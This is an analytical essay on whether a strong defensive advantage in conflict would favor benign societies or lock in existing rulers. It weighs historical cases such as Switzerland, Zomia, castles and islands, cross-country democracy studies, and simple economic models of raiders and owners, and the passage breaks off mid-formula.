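# Does Defense Dominance Favor Benign Values or Entrench Incumbents?

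## The question and how to judge it

Defense dominance means that holding territory, resources or power is much easier than taking them by force. The idea comes from the study of war between states. Writers on the long-run future have taken it up because some expect new technology, or the distances of outer space, to give defenders this advantage for a very long time. They disagree about who would benefit.

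Suppose two neighboring societies have equally strong defenses. In one, people vote, publish what they like and may leave. In the other, a tyrant rules by fear. The defenses protect the free society from the tyrant's army, but they also protect the tyrant from every other army, including one that might come to free his subjects. Whether such a world becomes kinder over the centuries or keeps the rulers it started with depends on what else happens within and between the societies.

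### What counts as cheap defense

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of defensive advantage in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He wrote that defense has the advantage when protecting and holding ground is easier than advancing, destroying and taking it. He separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether a state does better to strike or to wait, given the forces it already has. He thought that if defense is strong enough and states are roughly equal in size, conquest becomes next to impossible, and governments can stop putting self-preservation ahead of everything else.

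Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, expressed the question about money as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of 3:1, the attacker must spend three dollars for every dollar the defender has spent.

The ratio depends on who is attacking whom and what the attacker wants, however, as the blog The Course Correct illustrates with invented countries. A country on the plains that wants half of its mountainous neighbor might have to outspend it 3:1. If it wants the whole country, the ratio might fall to 1:1, because the neighbor has too few people to guard all of its land. Against another country with a long, exposed coast, the same attacker might need to spend only half of what the defender does. If the mountain country could in turn attack the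 plains for a sixth of what the plains would have to spend on defense, the product of the two ratios would be 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Both countries would then have a reason to attack, even though the mountain country is very hard to invade.

Anyone who predicts a defensive world therefore has to specify who can defend what against whom. The level of defense refers to who can defend themselves easily, whether a person, a town, a state or the state's ruler. Defense is easy both when a town can hold off the capital and when a palace can hold off the town, but the political effects are close to opposite. Strong walls at a tyrant's border don't determine whether his subjects could storm the palace.

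### Incumbents, selection and lock-in

An incumbent is whoever already holds territory, resources or power when attack stops being worthwhile, whatever their values and however they acquired it. In one of Jervis's examples, the incumbent is an invader. Germany overran part of France at the start of the First World War, and once the German army had dug in, the strength of the defense made it very hard for France and Britain to push it out. The initial allocation is the division of territory and resources at the moment when attack stops being worthwhile, and it may include a good deal that was recently stolen.

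Selection is a process in which some agents or practices gain a larger share of the world because they survive, grow or are copied more. This can happen through conquest, since a winner's way of life tends to spread with its borders, or through births, migration, trade and imitation.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by a drop in uncertainty, and William MacAskill endorses their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterward. In ordinary speech, lock-in suggests a state of affairs that nobody can escape, but this definition allows for later change. MacAskill notes that if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of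 government might still change dramatically, but the outcome of that contest would have changed what we should expect of the distant future. The definition has no sharp threshold, because "notable" and "far fewer" are matters of degree.

So in the two walled societies, one feature can lock in without another. Once the walls become unbeatable, who owns which valley is nearly settled, but whether the tyrant's heirs will still rule in a hundred years may be as uncertain as before. Much of the disagreement over defense dominance is about how often fixed borders also keep the same rulers and values in place.

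### Two kinds of benign values

"Benign" covers both being peaceful toward outsiders and being good to one's own members, and the two need to be judged separately. A tyrant who abuses his subjects may have no wish to attack his neighbors, and a republic that treats its citizens decently may still invade the country next door.

A government may attack others even if it doesn't want conquest. Jervis cites the Directory, which governed revolutionary France in 1799 and whose leaders believed that only an offensive could protect the Republic and its satellite regimes. A government in that position can avoid attacking if defense is easy. Its conduct toward outsiders then improves without any change in its values. Peace between well-defended societies is therefore real evidence of how they treat each other, but very weak evidence of how people live inside them.

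### The hope and the worry

The hope is that once aggression no longer brings gains, societies can move resources from armies to trade, science and comfort, and free and productive societies no longer lose out to ruthless ones. The free and productive societies would then prosper, and others would copy them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has offered a historical argument for this pattern.

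The worry is that defense dominance protects whoever gained control first, so tyrants keep what they have for as long as it lasts. Foreign armies have ended many bad governments, and MacAskill warns that conquest could stop being a source of political change.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports part of the hope that defense dominance favors benign values. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. As the advantage shifts toward offense, their welfare first falls and later recovers somewhat. But the model measures only the welfare of states, so a tyranny also benefits from needing fewer arms, and it may spend the savings on its secret police.

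### Removing a pressure is not reversing it

Even if conquest favors the ruthless and defense dominance ends conquest, it does not follow that defense dominance favors the gentle. That conclusion needs another premise, which people who hope defense dominance will favor benign values often omit.

Some simple arithmetic shows the gap. Say that ruthless societies once held a tenth of the world's land, and that conquest raised their share to half before defense became cheap. The end of conquest leaves them with half. For that share to shrink, some other process has to work against them. More generally, let *s* be the yearly rate at which the ruthless gain ground relative to everyone else, and split it into two parts:

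*s* = *c* + *g*

Here *c* is harsh societies' gain from conquest and *g* is their gain from everything else. Defense dominance pushes *c* toward zero and leaves *g*, but we can't infer the sign of *g* from defense dominance alone. If people flee harsh societies and copy pleasant ones, *g* is negative and defense dominance could favor benign values. If harsh societies have more children or claim empty land sooner, *g* is positive and they keep gaining without conquest. If harsh societies are closed, restricting trade, information and movement across their borders, *g* may be close to zero.

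In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, describes a scenario in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it forever and violence is ruled out. Even then, he says, there could be selection for the people who most want to grab stars. He qualifies this with Carl Shulman's argument that being obsessed with grabbing might give little advantage, because people with other goals can also take as much as possible early on and save it until they are safe.

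Shulman's reply is a version of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, doubts that this always holds. His test case is "locust-like" values, which seek only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else could not copy that strategy without destroying what they wanted to use. Carlsmith leaves open the physical question of whether burning a galaxy would increase speed at all, but the case is enough to show that bad values can still have an advantage in a world without conquest.

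Lifting the pressure could turn into selection against aggression in one way. Armies are expensive, and a society that keeps a large one after it has stopped winning anything will tend to fall behind a neighbor that does not. But this selection works only if falling behind harms the society, which strong defenses make less certain. It also wouldn't select against cruelty at home, which can require little spending.

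### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes the fullest case that defense is one of the things that could free the future from competition. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main precedent is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win when the two fought over territory. But early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and no one ever decided that the world should go this way.

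Assadi identifies three conditions, each of which could in principle stop competition from determining the future. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. Strong coordination could achieve the same without a central power. His small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, where in the 1970s the fishers limited licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the scheme themselves. A strong defensive advantage removes the need to agree, because a group that can ignore its competitors without losing influence over the future has no reason to match what they do.

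He thinks it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three were missing, and from this he derives a floor on its probability, assuming that humanity survives:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If a reader gives each of the three conditions a 40 percent chance of being met when the earlier ones fail, the floor is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. For the floor to fall below 1 percent, each of those chances, if equal, would have to be about 79 percent. The result is a floor because meeting a condition makes a chosen future possible but does not guarantee it. For example, a world government might ban nothing, and a well-defended people might keep competing out of habit.

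Assadi's section on defensive advantage is the shortest of the three and the most tentative. Its historical example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Until farmers had ships that could reach them, the sea acted as a very strong defense, and they kept a way of life that farming had displaced from most good land elsewhere. He also considers future groups that compete hard until they are safe and only then pursue what they value. He mentions that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach.

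He finds it unclear whether the ultimate balance of technology favors defense. Even if it does, people might have to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future, and he is unsure that they would. In the Hear This Idea interview he notes that defenders in space could see an attack coming from far off, but also that a small, fast projectile could wreck a planet from any direction, and he declines to pick a side. Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident that war in space favors defense, and their confidence surprises him. One reader who commented on his talk put the chance at perhaps 80 percent, while granting that the matter is obviously unclear.

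Another difficulty is who chooses. In Assadi's account, the leaders choose under a world government, while a strong defensive advantage leaves the choice to "local authorities," who can then disregard competitive pressure. That term covers both a town meeting and a tyrant. Assadi does not need to distinguish between them, because he defines an evolutionary future without reference to good or bad and asks only whether somebody was able to choose. The distinction is central, however, to whether defense dominance favors benign values.

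He does worry about tyranny under a world government, and he quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a global totalitarian state might last. Its ruling elite would have no outside world to show them directly that a better way of life was possible, and the state could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Strong defenses give every local tyrant much of the same protection from competition, because he can fall behind his rivals and survive. But strong defenses by themselves don't hide the free society next door. His officials can still see it, and his subjects can envy it and perhaps join it, unless he closes the border and takes away exit, the ability of members to leave with or without their property.

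### The tests

The hope that defense dominance favors benign values and the worry that it entrenches incumbents lead to different expectations, which we can check in turn. The first test is whether places where defense was easy became free and stayed free. Even if they did, easy defense may not have been the cause, so the second test is how the rewards of plunder and production change when owners can keep what they have. If plunder becomes unprofitable, we also need to examine who held what at the start, because protecting every holding also protects stolen ones.

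An unjust allocation is not enough to reject defense, because the alternative, conquest, might be worse. Comparing the two requires asking how often war, or the threat of it, has replaced bad governments with better ones, and how much harm it did. Where rescue from outside is no longer possible, change from within matters more, and the level of defense determines whether subjects can still remove a ruler. Without conquest, people would still move, trade, raise children and imitate their neighbors. The last test is whether selection through these processes favors societies that treat their members well, and whether a closed society can block these processes.

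## Do free societies last where defense is easy?

Buterin makes his historical argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. He prefers the protective kind partly because conflict then kills fewer people and wastes less wealth. He also thinks that open governments that respect freedom thrive more easily where defense is easy, and that people rarely appreciate this benefit.

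Buterin's first example is Switzerland, which many people consider the closest real-world approximation of a classical-liberal utopia. Its provinces, the cantons, hold much of the power, voters settle major decisions by referendum, and many locals can't name the president. Buterin credits the country's survival under intense political pressure to clever strategy and its mountains. He says mountains also largely explain the independence of the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia and southern China. He contrasts these places with the open grassland of the Eurasian steppes. He also cites the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers, protected by water, with continental ones. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he named the British Empire as an island power that valued freedom and trade, and said that people on the Mongolian steppes had to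 conquer or be conquered.

He thinks the combination of easy voluntary trade and difficult invasion, which Switzerland and the island states had, is ideal for human flourishing. Strong defense without trade doesn't meet that ideal.

Buterin restated the argument in *d/acc* (2025), whose title is his shorthand for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration of technology. He wants new technology to favor defense without giving central authorities more power, so that defense works as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." He considers these two aims inherently linked. Decentralized, democratic or liberal government does best where defense is easy, he writes, and he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest where defense is hard.

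The castle exception matters because it shows that easy defense can protect the strongest too. Easy defense may be necessary for free government, but it isn't sufficient. Adding the condition that power must not flow to the center doesn't rule out castles, because feudalism was very decentralized, and lords with strong walls were a constant problem for kings. The castle differs from the Swiss village in who controlled the defenses, since the walls belonged to the lord. *My techno-optimism* had already noted that distance from a central power can leave room for "local hegemons to steal and oppress."

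### Switzerland and its subjects

Swiss history supports Buterin's argument. For centuries, while princes ruled most of Europe, male citizens in mountain cantons such as Uri, Schwyz and Glarus met in the open air to elect officials and vote on laws. Terrain helped these cantons win their independence. At Morgarten in 1315, men of Schwyz and their allies trapped a Habsburg army between a hillside and a lake, where its knights could hardly maneuver.

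But the cantons also ruled other people as subjects. The Confederates took Aargau from the Habsburgs in 1415 and Thurgau in 1460. Bern seized Vaud in 1536, and several cantons jointly held the Italian-speaking valleys of what is now Ticino. They governed these lands through bailiffs, some of whom had paid for the post and recovered the money from the people they taxed and judged. Self-rule was uneven inside the cantons too. A small circle of families ran Bern, and when peasants in Bern, Lucerne and neighboring territories rebelled in 1653, the authorities crushed the revolt by force.

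The subject territories lasted until 1798, when a French army invaded and the old Confederation collapsed. The French emptied Bern's treasury and killed hundreds of people in the canton of Nidwalden. They also ended the legal subjection of Vaud, Aargau, Thurgau and Ticino, which became cantons in 1803. Until the invasion, Swiss defenses had preserved both the freedom of the citizens and the subjection of everyone else.

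The cantons were not especially peaceful toward outsiders either. From the fifteenth century to the nineteenth they supplied regiments to foreign rulers, above all the kings of France, who paid pensions to leading Swiss families in return. At Malplaquet in 1709, Swiss regiments fought each other from opposite sides. The federal constitution of 1848 banned new contracts to supply troops. The trade complicates the formula of easy commerce and difficult invasion, because one of the main Swiss exports was soldiers whom foreign rulers could use to invade. It also gave France a reason besides the Alps to keep the Confederation intact.

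Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Buterin lists referendums among the country's virtues, but male voters used one in 1959 to reject women's suffrage by about two to one. The mountain canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden denied women the vote in local elections until 1990, when the distant federal supreme court extended a political freedom that local self-rule had withheld.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin cites Switzerland, which stayed independent during the Second World War even though Nazi-held territory surrounded it for about four years. The Swiss army, however, planned to retreat into the Alps and give up the lower-lying plateau where most of the population lived, so the mountains would have protected the army much better than the people. The mountains did make an invasion less attractive, since the defenders could blow up the rail tunnels that linked Germany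 to Italy. But Switzerland also let German freight use those tunnels and bought German gold, so historians can't credit the terrain alone for its independence.

### Refuge and raiding in Zomia

The idea that Zomia was a haven of freedom comes from political scientist James Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), which applied the name to the highlands from central Vietnam to northeastern India, an area of about 2.5 million square kilometers with roughly a hundred million people. Scott argued that over two thousand years the hill peoples had fled the slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labor, epidemics and wars that came with states in the valleys. Lowlanders saw them instead as primitives who had never learned to live in a state. The hill peoples lived scattered over rugged ground, moved often and kept flexible family structures and largely oral cultures, all of which made them hard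 to govern and kept states from forming among them.

If Scott is right, Zomia is an odd example of defense dominance. Its people mostly abandoned territory rather than defend it, and moved to places that soldiers and tax collectors struggled to reach. This is closer to exit than to defense, and it requires empty or thinly settled land. By Scott's account, the refuge also lasted only as long as the hills were hard to reach. He warns that his analysis makes little sense after 1945, because railroads, all-weather roads, aircraft and telephones let governments project power into the hills.

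His list of other fugitives from states, which includes the Marsh Arabs and the Cossacks, further weakens the contrast between mountains and steppes. The Cossacks lived on the Eurasian steppe, which Buterin treats as the opposite of a governance utopia, yet they governed themselves through assemblies that elected their leaders. They also raided their neighbors.

Specialists both admired and doubted the book. A reviewer for New Mandala (2010), a website on Southeast Asian affairs, valued it for the questions it raised but expected careful readers to come away skeptical. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, the historian Victor Lieberman (2010) closely examined the evidence for flight and found that Scott's sources mostly describe people moving within what is now China, or from one set of hills to another. The earliest specific reference he could find in the book to a move from China into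 the Southeast Asian hills concerned a failed revolt in 1807. He cited the anthropologist Jean Michaud for the view that substantial migrations from southern China began only in the 1860s. He also disputed Scott's claim that royal courts could not extract grain from more than 300 kilometers away, since Burmese capitals drew large rice levies from a region 700 kilometers away.

Whatever people's reasons for living in the hills, the evidence on slavery raises doubts about how free they were there. Scott says that slave-raiding by the Burmese and Thai states drove people into the highlands. But hill groups also raided one another for slaves, so escaping those states did not guarantee freedom. Lieberman notes that hill groups sold some captives to the lowlands but kept a great many for themselves. He also cites research on exceptionally high levels of violence in societies without states, including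 studies of highland New Guinea, whose interior was almost entirely beyond the reach of coastal slavers.

Hill terrain could keep the valley state out, but it did not determine who ruled in the hills. In the 1950s, the anthropologist Edmund Leach described Kachin communities in northern Burma that alternated between rule by hereditary chiefs and a more equal order. Later scholars have criticized his theory of this alternation, but both arrangements existed in the same mountains. Scott himself allows for "parasitic state forms in the hills" that copied the kingdoms below.

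### Castles and clans

From around the year 1000, lords in much of western Europe built castles, at first as towers on earth mounds and later in stone. A few dozen men could hold a castle against a much larger force. A besieger had to feed his army in the field and often relied on vassals who owed him only a limited term of service, so a king found it expensive to punish even one disobedient lord. Villagers had few places to appeal, and the garrison could make them hand over grain, labor and fees for the use of the lord's mill. During the English civil war of the 1130s and 1140s, a monk at Peterborough wrote that lords forced people to build castles and then tortured anyone they suspected of having money. Monks had lost property to these lords and had reason to make them look bad. Historians disagree about how typical such abuses were, but there is much less doubt that castles protected lords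 from both the king and the villagers.

Walls like those of a castle could also protect a self-governing town. The walled cities of northern Italy defied the German emperor in the twelfth century and elected their own magistrates. Like the Swiss cantons, many of them went on to rule the surrounding countryside, whose inhabitants had no part in the elections. Castles and cities were defended in much the same way, but their governments differed because different people manned the walls.

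Mountains could protect a clan chief's power as a castle protected a baron's. In the Scottish Highlands of the early eighteenth century, chiefs inherited the right to hold private courts, and some could hang offenders. They drew fighting men from among their tenants, and in the Jacobite rising of 1745 some recruiters threatened to burn the houses of men who refused to join. Clans had feuded and raided one another's cattle for generations. The British government began building military roads into the region in the 1720s, and after it defeated the rising it abolished most of the private courts. The mountains did not create these courts, since landowners in the Scottish Lowlands had held them too, but they made it harder for anyone to enforce a rival law. That did not make the tenants free citizens.

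### Choosing cases by their outcome

Switzerland and the Highlands are both rugged, so a writer can argue that mountains favor freedom, or that they don't, by choosing which one to cite. A list of free societies with strong defenses can't show that defenses favor freedom, because it leaves out well-defended places that were not free.

Suppose that 8 of 40 regions with strong natural defenses were free, as were 32 of 160 regions without them. The rate is 20 percent in both groups, so natural defenses make no difference in this example. A writer could still make them appear to matter by comparing the eight free regions that had strong defenses with some of the 128 unfree regions that lacked them.

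Buterin does better than a list of successes, because he includes the steppes as a place where defense was hard and government was harsh. But his 2023 examples still come from only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Free at home | Not free at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense easy** | Swiss citizens, some of Zomia | Castle lordships, Highland chiefs, Swiss subject lands |
| **Defense hard** | Cossack communities | Much of the steppe |

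The 2025 remark about castles belongs in the upper right, though Buterin treats castles as the wrong kind of defense and doesn't count them as evidence against the general claim. If every oppressive fortress is the wrong kind, no case could count as evidence against the claim. It is testable only if someone specifies the right kind in advance, for instance as defense that ordinary residents control.

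### Islands, mountains and harbors

In studies that compare many countries rather than handpicked cases, islands tend to score as more democratic. The political scientist Axel Hadenius reported in 1992 that island states averaged 7.1 on a ten-point scale of democracy, against 3.6 for other states. He attributed the gap to the larger share of Protestants on islands, but other scholars have disputed that explanation.

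*Island Status, Country Size and Institutional Quality in Former Colonies* (Congdon Fors, 2007) found that former colonies on islands had significantly better institutions, even after controlling for a number of other differences between countries, and that larger countries had worse ones. Islands and small countries also tended to be richer, but that advantage disappeared in regressions that included the rule of law, which fits the idea that good institutions made them richer. A later version, *Do island states have better institutions?* (Congdon Fors, 2014), treats democracy and the rule of law as separate outcomes. Neither paper can show that the sea helped by keeping invaders out, since islands are usually also small and close to shipping routes.

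Gerring, Wig and colleagues (2018), in *Harbors and Democracy*, measured access to shipping directly. They divided the world's land into cells about 50 kilometers across, measured the distance from each cell to the nearest of 2,134 natural harbors listed in a world index of ports, and averaged these distances for each country. They then compared the averages with yearly scores on a seven-point scale of electoral democracy for 193 countries from 1800 onward. A country whose territory lay 500 kilometers farther from a harbor scored about one point lower, roughly the difference between Malaysia and Morocco in 2015. The countries farthest from harbors, at about 1,800 kilometers, scored more than three points lower than those nearest to them.

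The team then added other geographic features one at a time, keeping harbor distance in the model. Islands scored about 0.56 points higher than other countries, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Average elevation and ruggedness had no detectable relationship with democracy. *Modalities of Geography* (2022), a chapter in the book that followed, tested mountains and islands again, along with climate, irrigation and agriculture. Only distance from the equator held up as a predictor, and European ancestry accounted for all of its effect.

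This is evidence against the view that mountains make countries free, but a national average could hide opposite effects on freedom that cancel out. Rugged land along a border helps a government keep out foreign armies, while rugged land in the interior helps a village, a rebel or a local boss keep out the government. The sample also includes only states since 1800, so it leaves out medieval castles and most of Zomia's history.

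Another test by Gerring and colleagues came closer to Buterin's mechanism. The political scientist Manus Midlarsky had argued in 1995 that sea borders promote democracy by reducing the threat of war. If so, a country's record of armed conflict should help explain the link between oceans and democracy. When Gerring and colleagues controlled for that record, the harbor estimate barely changed, and conflict had no significant relationship with democracy. This is evidence against the idea that the sea favors democracy by keeping countries out of war. It is weaker evidence about ease of defense, because a well-defended country may fight many wars abroad, as Britain did, and a vulnerable one may give in to threats without fighting.

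### Defense, trade or size

A natural harbor opens a place to merchants, migrants and books, but also to invaders. Gerring and colleagues point out that states open to the ocean are vulnerable to attack and that European conquerors arrived through the harbors. Yet places with natural harbors tend to be more democratic, which we might not expect if easy defense were the main cause of free government.

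The researchers explain this partly through people's ability to leave. Merchants could sail to another port if a ruler taxed them too heavily, so rulers bargained with them. Inland wealth took the form of land, which its owners could not carry away. The researchers also used a mediation analysis, which estimates what share of a relationship passes through an intermediate factor. Income per person accounted for 49 percent of the link between harbors and democracy, the share of people speaking a European language for 50 percent, and imports as a share of the economy for only 13 percent. These figures overlap, so they can't be added up. Trade may matter more than the imports figure suggests, since a port's present wealth may come from centuries of earlier commerce.

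The strength of a country's navy relative to its army accounted for about 16 percent. This part of the harbor evidence most resembles Buterin's argument. Ships cannot patrol the countryside or easily carry out a coup, so a ruler who defends the country with a fleet has fewer soldiers with whom to repress it. A land power needs a large standing army, or leaves control to landlords and local bosses. On this account, the form of defense matters because it affects the balance of power between ruler and subjects. Relying on a navy does not protect people overseas. The British fleet was of little use for policing English villages, but it carried troops to Ireland and India, and Britain, Buterin's example of a free island power, also ruled the largest empire in history.

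*The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy* (Gerring, Apfeld and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis using an estimate of where harbors should form, based on how jagged each coastline is. This reduces the risk that the result reflects well-governed countries building more ports. Distance to a harbor then accounted for about a third of the variation in democracy, and European ancestry for about two-fifths. The book stresses that settlers often set up representative government only for themselves. They could hold elections without losing control where they were a majority, but often resisted them where they were a minority. As in the Swiss cantons, some of this democracy depended on excluding people whose land the voters had taken.

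Small size is the remaining possible explanation. Gerring, Apfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms*, found support for the idea that harbors promote democracy partly through state size, and Congdon Fors found worse institutions in larger countries. The 2018 study, however, found no relationship between land area and democracy once it controlled for harbor distance. If small size helps, it probably doesn't do so by strengthening defenses, because small states are usually easier to overrun. In 1978 about fifty mercenaries landed in the Comoros, an island state off East Africa, and overthrew its government. Small island democracies survive largely because nobody with a strong army wants to take them, or because a stronger power would object.

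Strong defenses without openness have a poor record of producing free government. Castle lords and Highland chiefs were well defended but had little openness, and Tokugawa Japan was an island state whose rulers deliberately restricted contact with the outside. The statistics favor openness to trade, people and ideas over physical protection as a cause of free government. They provide much less evidence on whether protection helps a free society survive once it exists.

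On that point, Dithmarschen, a flat region on the North Sea coast of what is now Germany, supports Buterin's view better than Zomia does. Its farmers ran a republic in the late Middle Ages. When the Danish king invaded in 1500 with a much larger force, they opened the dikes and destroyed his army in the flooded marsh. In 1559 a better-prepared army came back in dry weather and conquered them, ending the republic. Without the marsh, the farmers would probably have lost their republic two generations earlier, though the marsh wasn't what had made them self-governing.

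## What cheap defense does to raiders and owners

The farmers of Dithmarschen only had to open their dikes, while the Danish king had to hire, feed and march thousands of men to reach them. A model can separate the effects of such an advantage from those of trade, size and ancestry, which the historical record mixes together. Economists usually treat a fight as a contest in which each side's chance of winning depends on what both sides spend. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys these models and compares the formula relating weapons to the chance of victory with the one relating labor and machines to the goods they produce.

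### One raider and one owner

Suppose an owner holds land worth *V* = 100. A raider spends *a* on attack, the owner spends *d* on defense, and the raider takes the land with probability

*a* / (*a* + θ*d*)

θ measures the defensive advantage. At θ = 1, a raider and an owner who spend the same amount have even odds of winning. At θ = 9, one unit of defense offsets nine units of attack, so a raider who spends as much as the owner wins one time in ten. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio of 3:1 corresponds roughly to θ = 3, if an even chance of winning is good enough for the attacker. Both sides lose what they spend, whoever wins.

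The raider's expected net gain is *Va*/(*a* + θ*d*) − *a*, and the owner's is *V*θ*d*/(*a* + θ*d*) − *d*. Each side keeps adding to its spending until one more unit improves its prospects by exactly one unit. For the raider that happens when

*V*θ*d* / (*a* + θ*d*)² = 1

and for the owner when

*V*θ*a* / (*a* + θ*d*)² = 1

These equations differ only in having *d* or *a* on top, so both can hold only if *a* = *d*. Substituting one for the other gives what each side spends:

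*a* = *d* = θ*V* / (1 + θ)²

The raider then nets *V*/(1 + θ)² and the owner nets θ²*V*/(1 + θ)².

| θ | Each side spends | Raider's chance of winning | Raider's net gain | Owner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 1 | 81 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 |

Raiding goes from a decent living to almost nothing. The owner gains because he wins more often and because he needs fewer arms.

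But low military spending does not by itself show that owners are safe. If the attacker has the advantage, at θ = 1/9, each side again spends 9, but now the raider nets 81 and the owner 1. Spending peaks when the sides are evenly matched and falls as either side gains an advantage. The two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* likewise shows that a larger offensive advantage can, under certain conditions, lead to better outcomes.

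### When the owner arms first

In the table the two sides choose at the same moment, and some raiding always remains. But walls usually stand before the raiders arrive. A raider who can see what the owner has spent does best to spend

*a* = √(*V*θ*d*) − θ*d*

which falls to zero once θ*d* reaches *V*. So an owner who arms first can deter raiding altogether by spending *V*/θ. At θ = 9 that is 11.11, a little more than the 9 in the table, and it leaves the owner 88.89 instead of 81. At θ = 99 it is 1.01. At θ = 1 it would be 100, the whole value of the land. Full deterrence is worth buying only when θ is at least 2. Below that, the owner does better to spend less and put up with some raids.

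Grossman points out in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* that this kind of deterrence works only if the owner can't take the spending back. A stone wall meets that condition better than a militia that disbands for the harvest. Grossman also considers other reasons why people leave each other's property alone, including legal title, customary respect for owners, repeated dealings and a fixed cost of mounting any challenge. If the raider must pay a fixed 25 for boats before spending anything on weapons, the owner's cost of deterrence falls to a quarter of what it was. Grossman observes that most international borders go unchallenged most of the time, and that nearly everyone guards against theft although few people steal.

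Cheap defense can therefore end raiding without making anyone less greedy, since the raider in this model wants the land as much at θ = 99 as at θ = 1.

The owner's conduct also makes no difference in the formulas, which depend only on *V* and θ. A ruler who draws 100 a year from free farmers and one who draws 100 a year from slaves both spend 1.01 on safety and keep 98.99.

Suppose instead that a wasteful owner gets only 20 from land that would be worth 100 to the raider. If attack and defense are evenly matched and the owner moves first, he does best to spend 1. The raider responds with 9, and the owner has a one in ten chance of keeping the land. At θ = 99, the owner spends 1.01 and keeps it for certain. The evenly matched contest tended to move land to whoever valued it most, and a large defensive advantage prevents this. Whether that is a loss depends on why the raider wanted the land.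 A liberator who wants to free the slaves and a slaver who would work them harder might both value it at 100, and the model does not distinguish between them.

### From plunder to production

The raider considered so far only raids. In Grossman's model, two sides have claims to land, and each divides its time among guarding its own claim, challenging the other's and producing. Suppose land and labor matter equally in production. If attack is almost as effective as defense, the two sides spend about a third of their time guarding and challenging. That share falls to about 15 percent at a nine-to-one defensive advantage and about 2 percent at ninety-nine to one. The security of each claim depends only on the defensive advantage, not on how much land is at stake. The model therefore supports the hopeful side's expectation of a peace dividend.

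The benefit of a defensive advantage does not extend to things that nobody owns yet. Grossman models these separately, without a defensive advantage, and assumes that people obtain shares of a common pool in proportion to the effort they put into grabbing. If land and labor are again equally important, two contestants each spend a third of their time grabbing, and ten each spend nearly half. A defensive advantage can protect a claim once someone has made it, but in this model it does nothing to reduce the rush for open land or, some day, for unclaimed star systems.

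Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. In Duffy and Kim (2003), *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, groups of ten people chose in each of thirty rounds whether to be producers or predators. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defense. The payoffs heavily favored predators, and theory predicted that about 77 percent of the group would become predators and that producers would spend the same share of their time on defense. The groups came fairly close. But producers often spent too little time on defense, which tempted too many others into predation. In a few rounds of one session, everyone became a predator.

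In other sessions, an eleventh participant set one level of defense for all producers. When producers had to spend 80 percent of their time on defense, predation was no longer profitable, and the groups soon settled near the predicted outcome, with almost no predators. In the model, a producer is then nearly four times better off than under anarchy, even after the time spent on defense. Some of the participants who set the level tried to lower it, hoping to do without both defense and predators, but they had little success.

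Duffy and Kim paid the person in charge exactly what a producer earned, so that person had good reason to protect the producers and no reason to exploit them. They left the case of a ruler who maximizes his own welfare for later research. The experiment therefore supports the claim that enough defense ends predation from outside, but it does not test what happens when whoever controls the defense preys on the producers.

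### Stability and unequal wealth

If no raider can win, does a world of separate owners last? Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who helped found this field, used "anarchy" for any system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples in *Anarchy and its breakdown* (2009), a chapter version of his article, range from struggles between nations to gang warfare in Chicago and elephant seals fighting over females. He insisted that anarchy, unlike chaos, can settle into a stable order, but it can also collapse into a hierarchy or into "amorphy," in which nobody holds resources and everyone consumes them on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

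According to Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, anarchy lasts only if incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive and if fighting is not too decisive. Decisiveness is different from defensive advantage. It describes how much difference an edge in spending makes, and modelers represent it by raising each side's spending to a power *m*:

*aᵐ* / (*aᵐ* + θ*dᵐ*)

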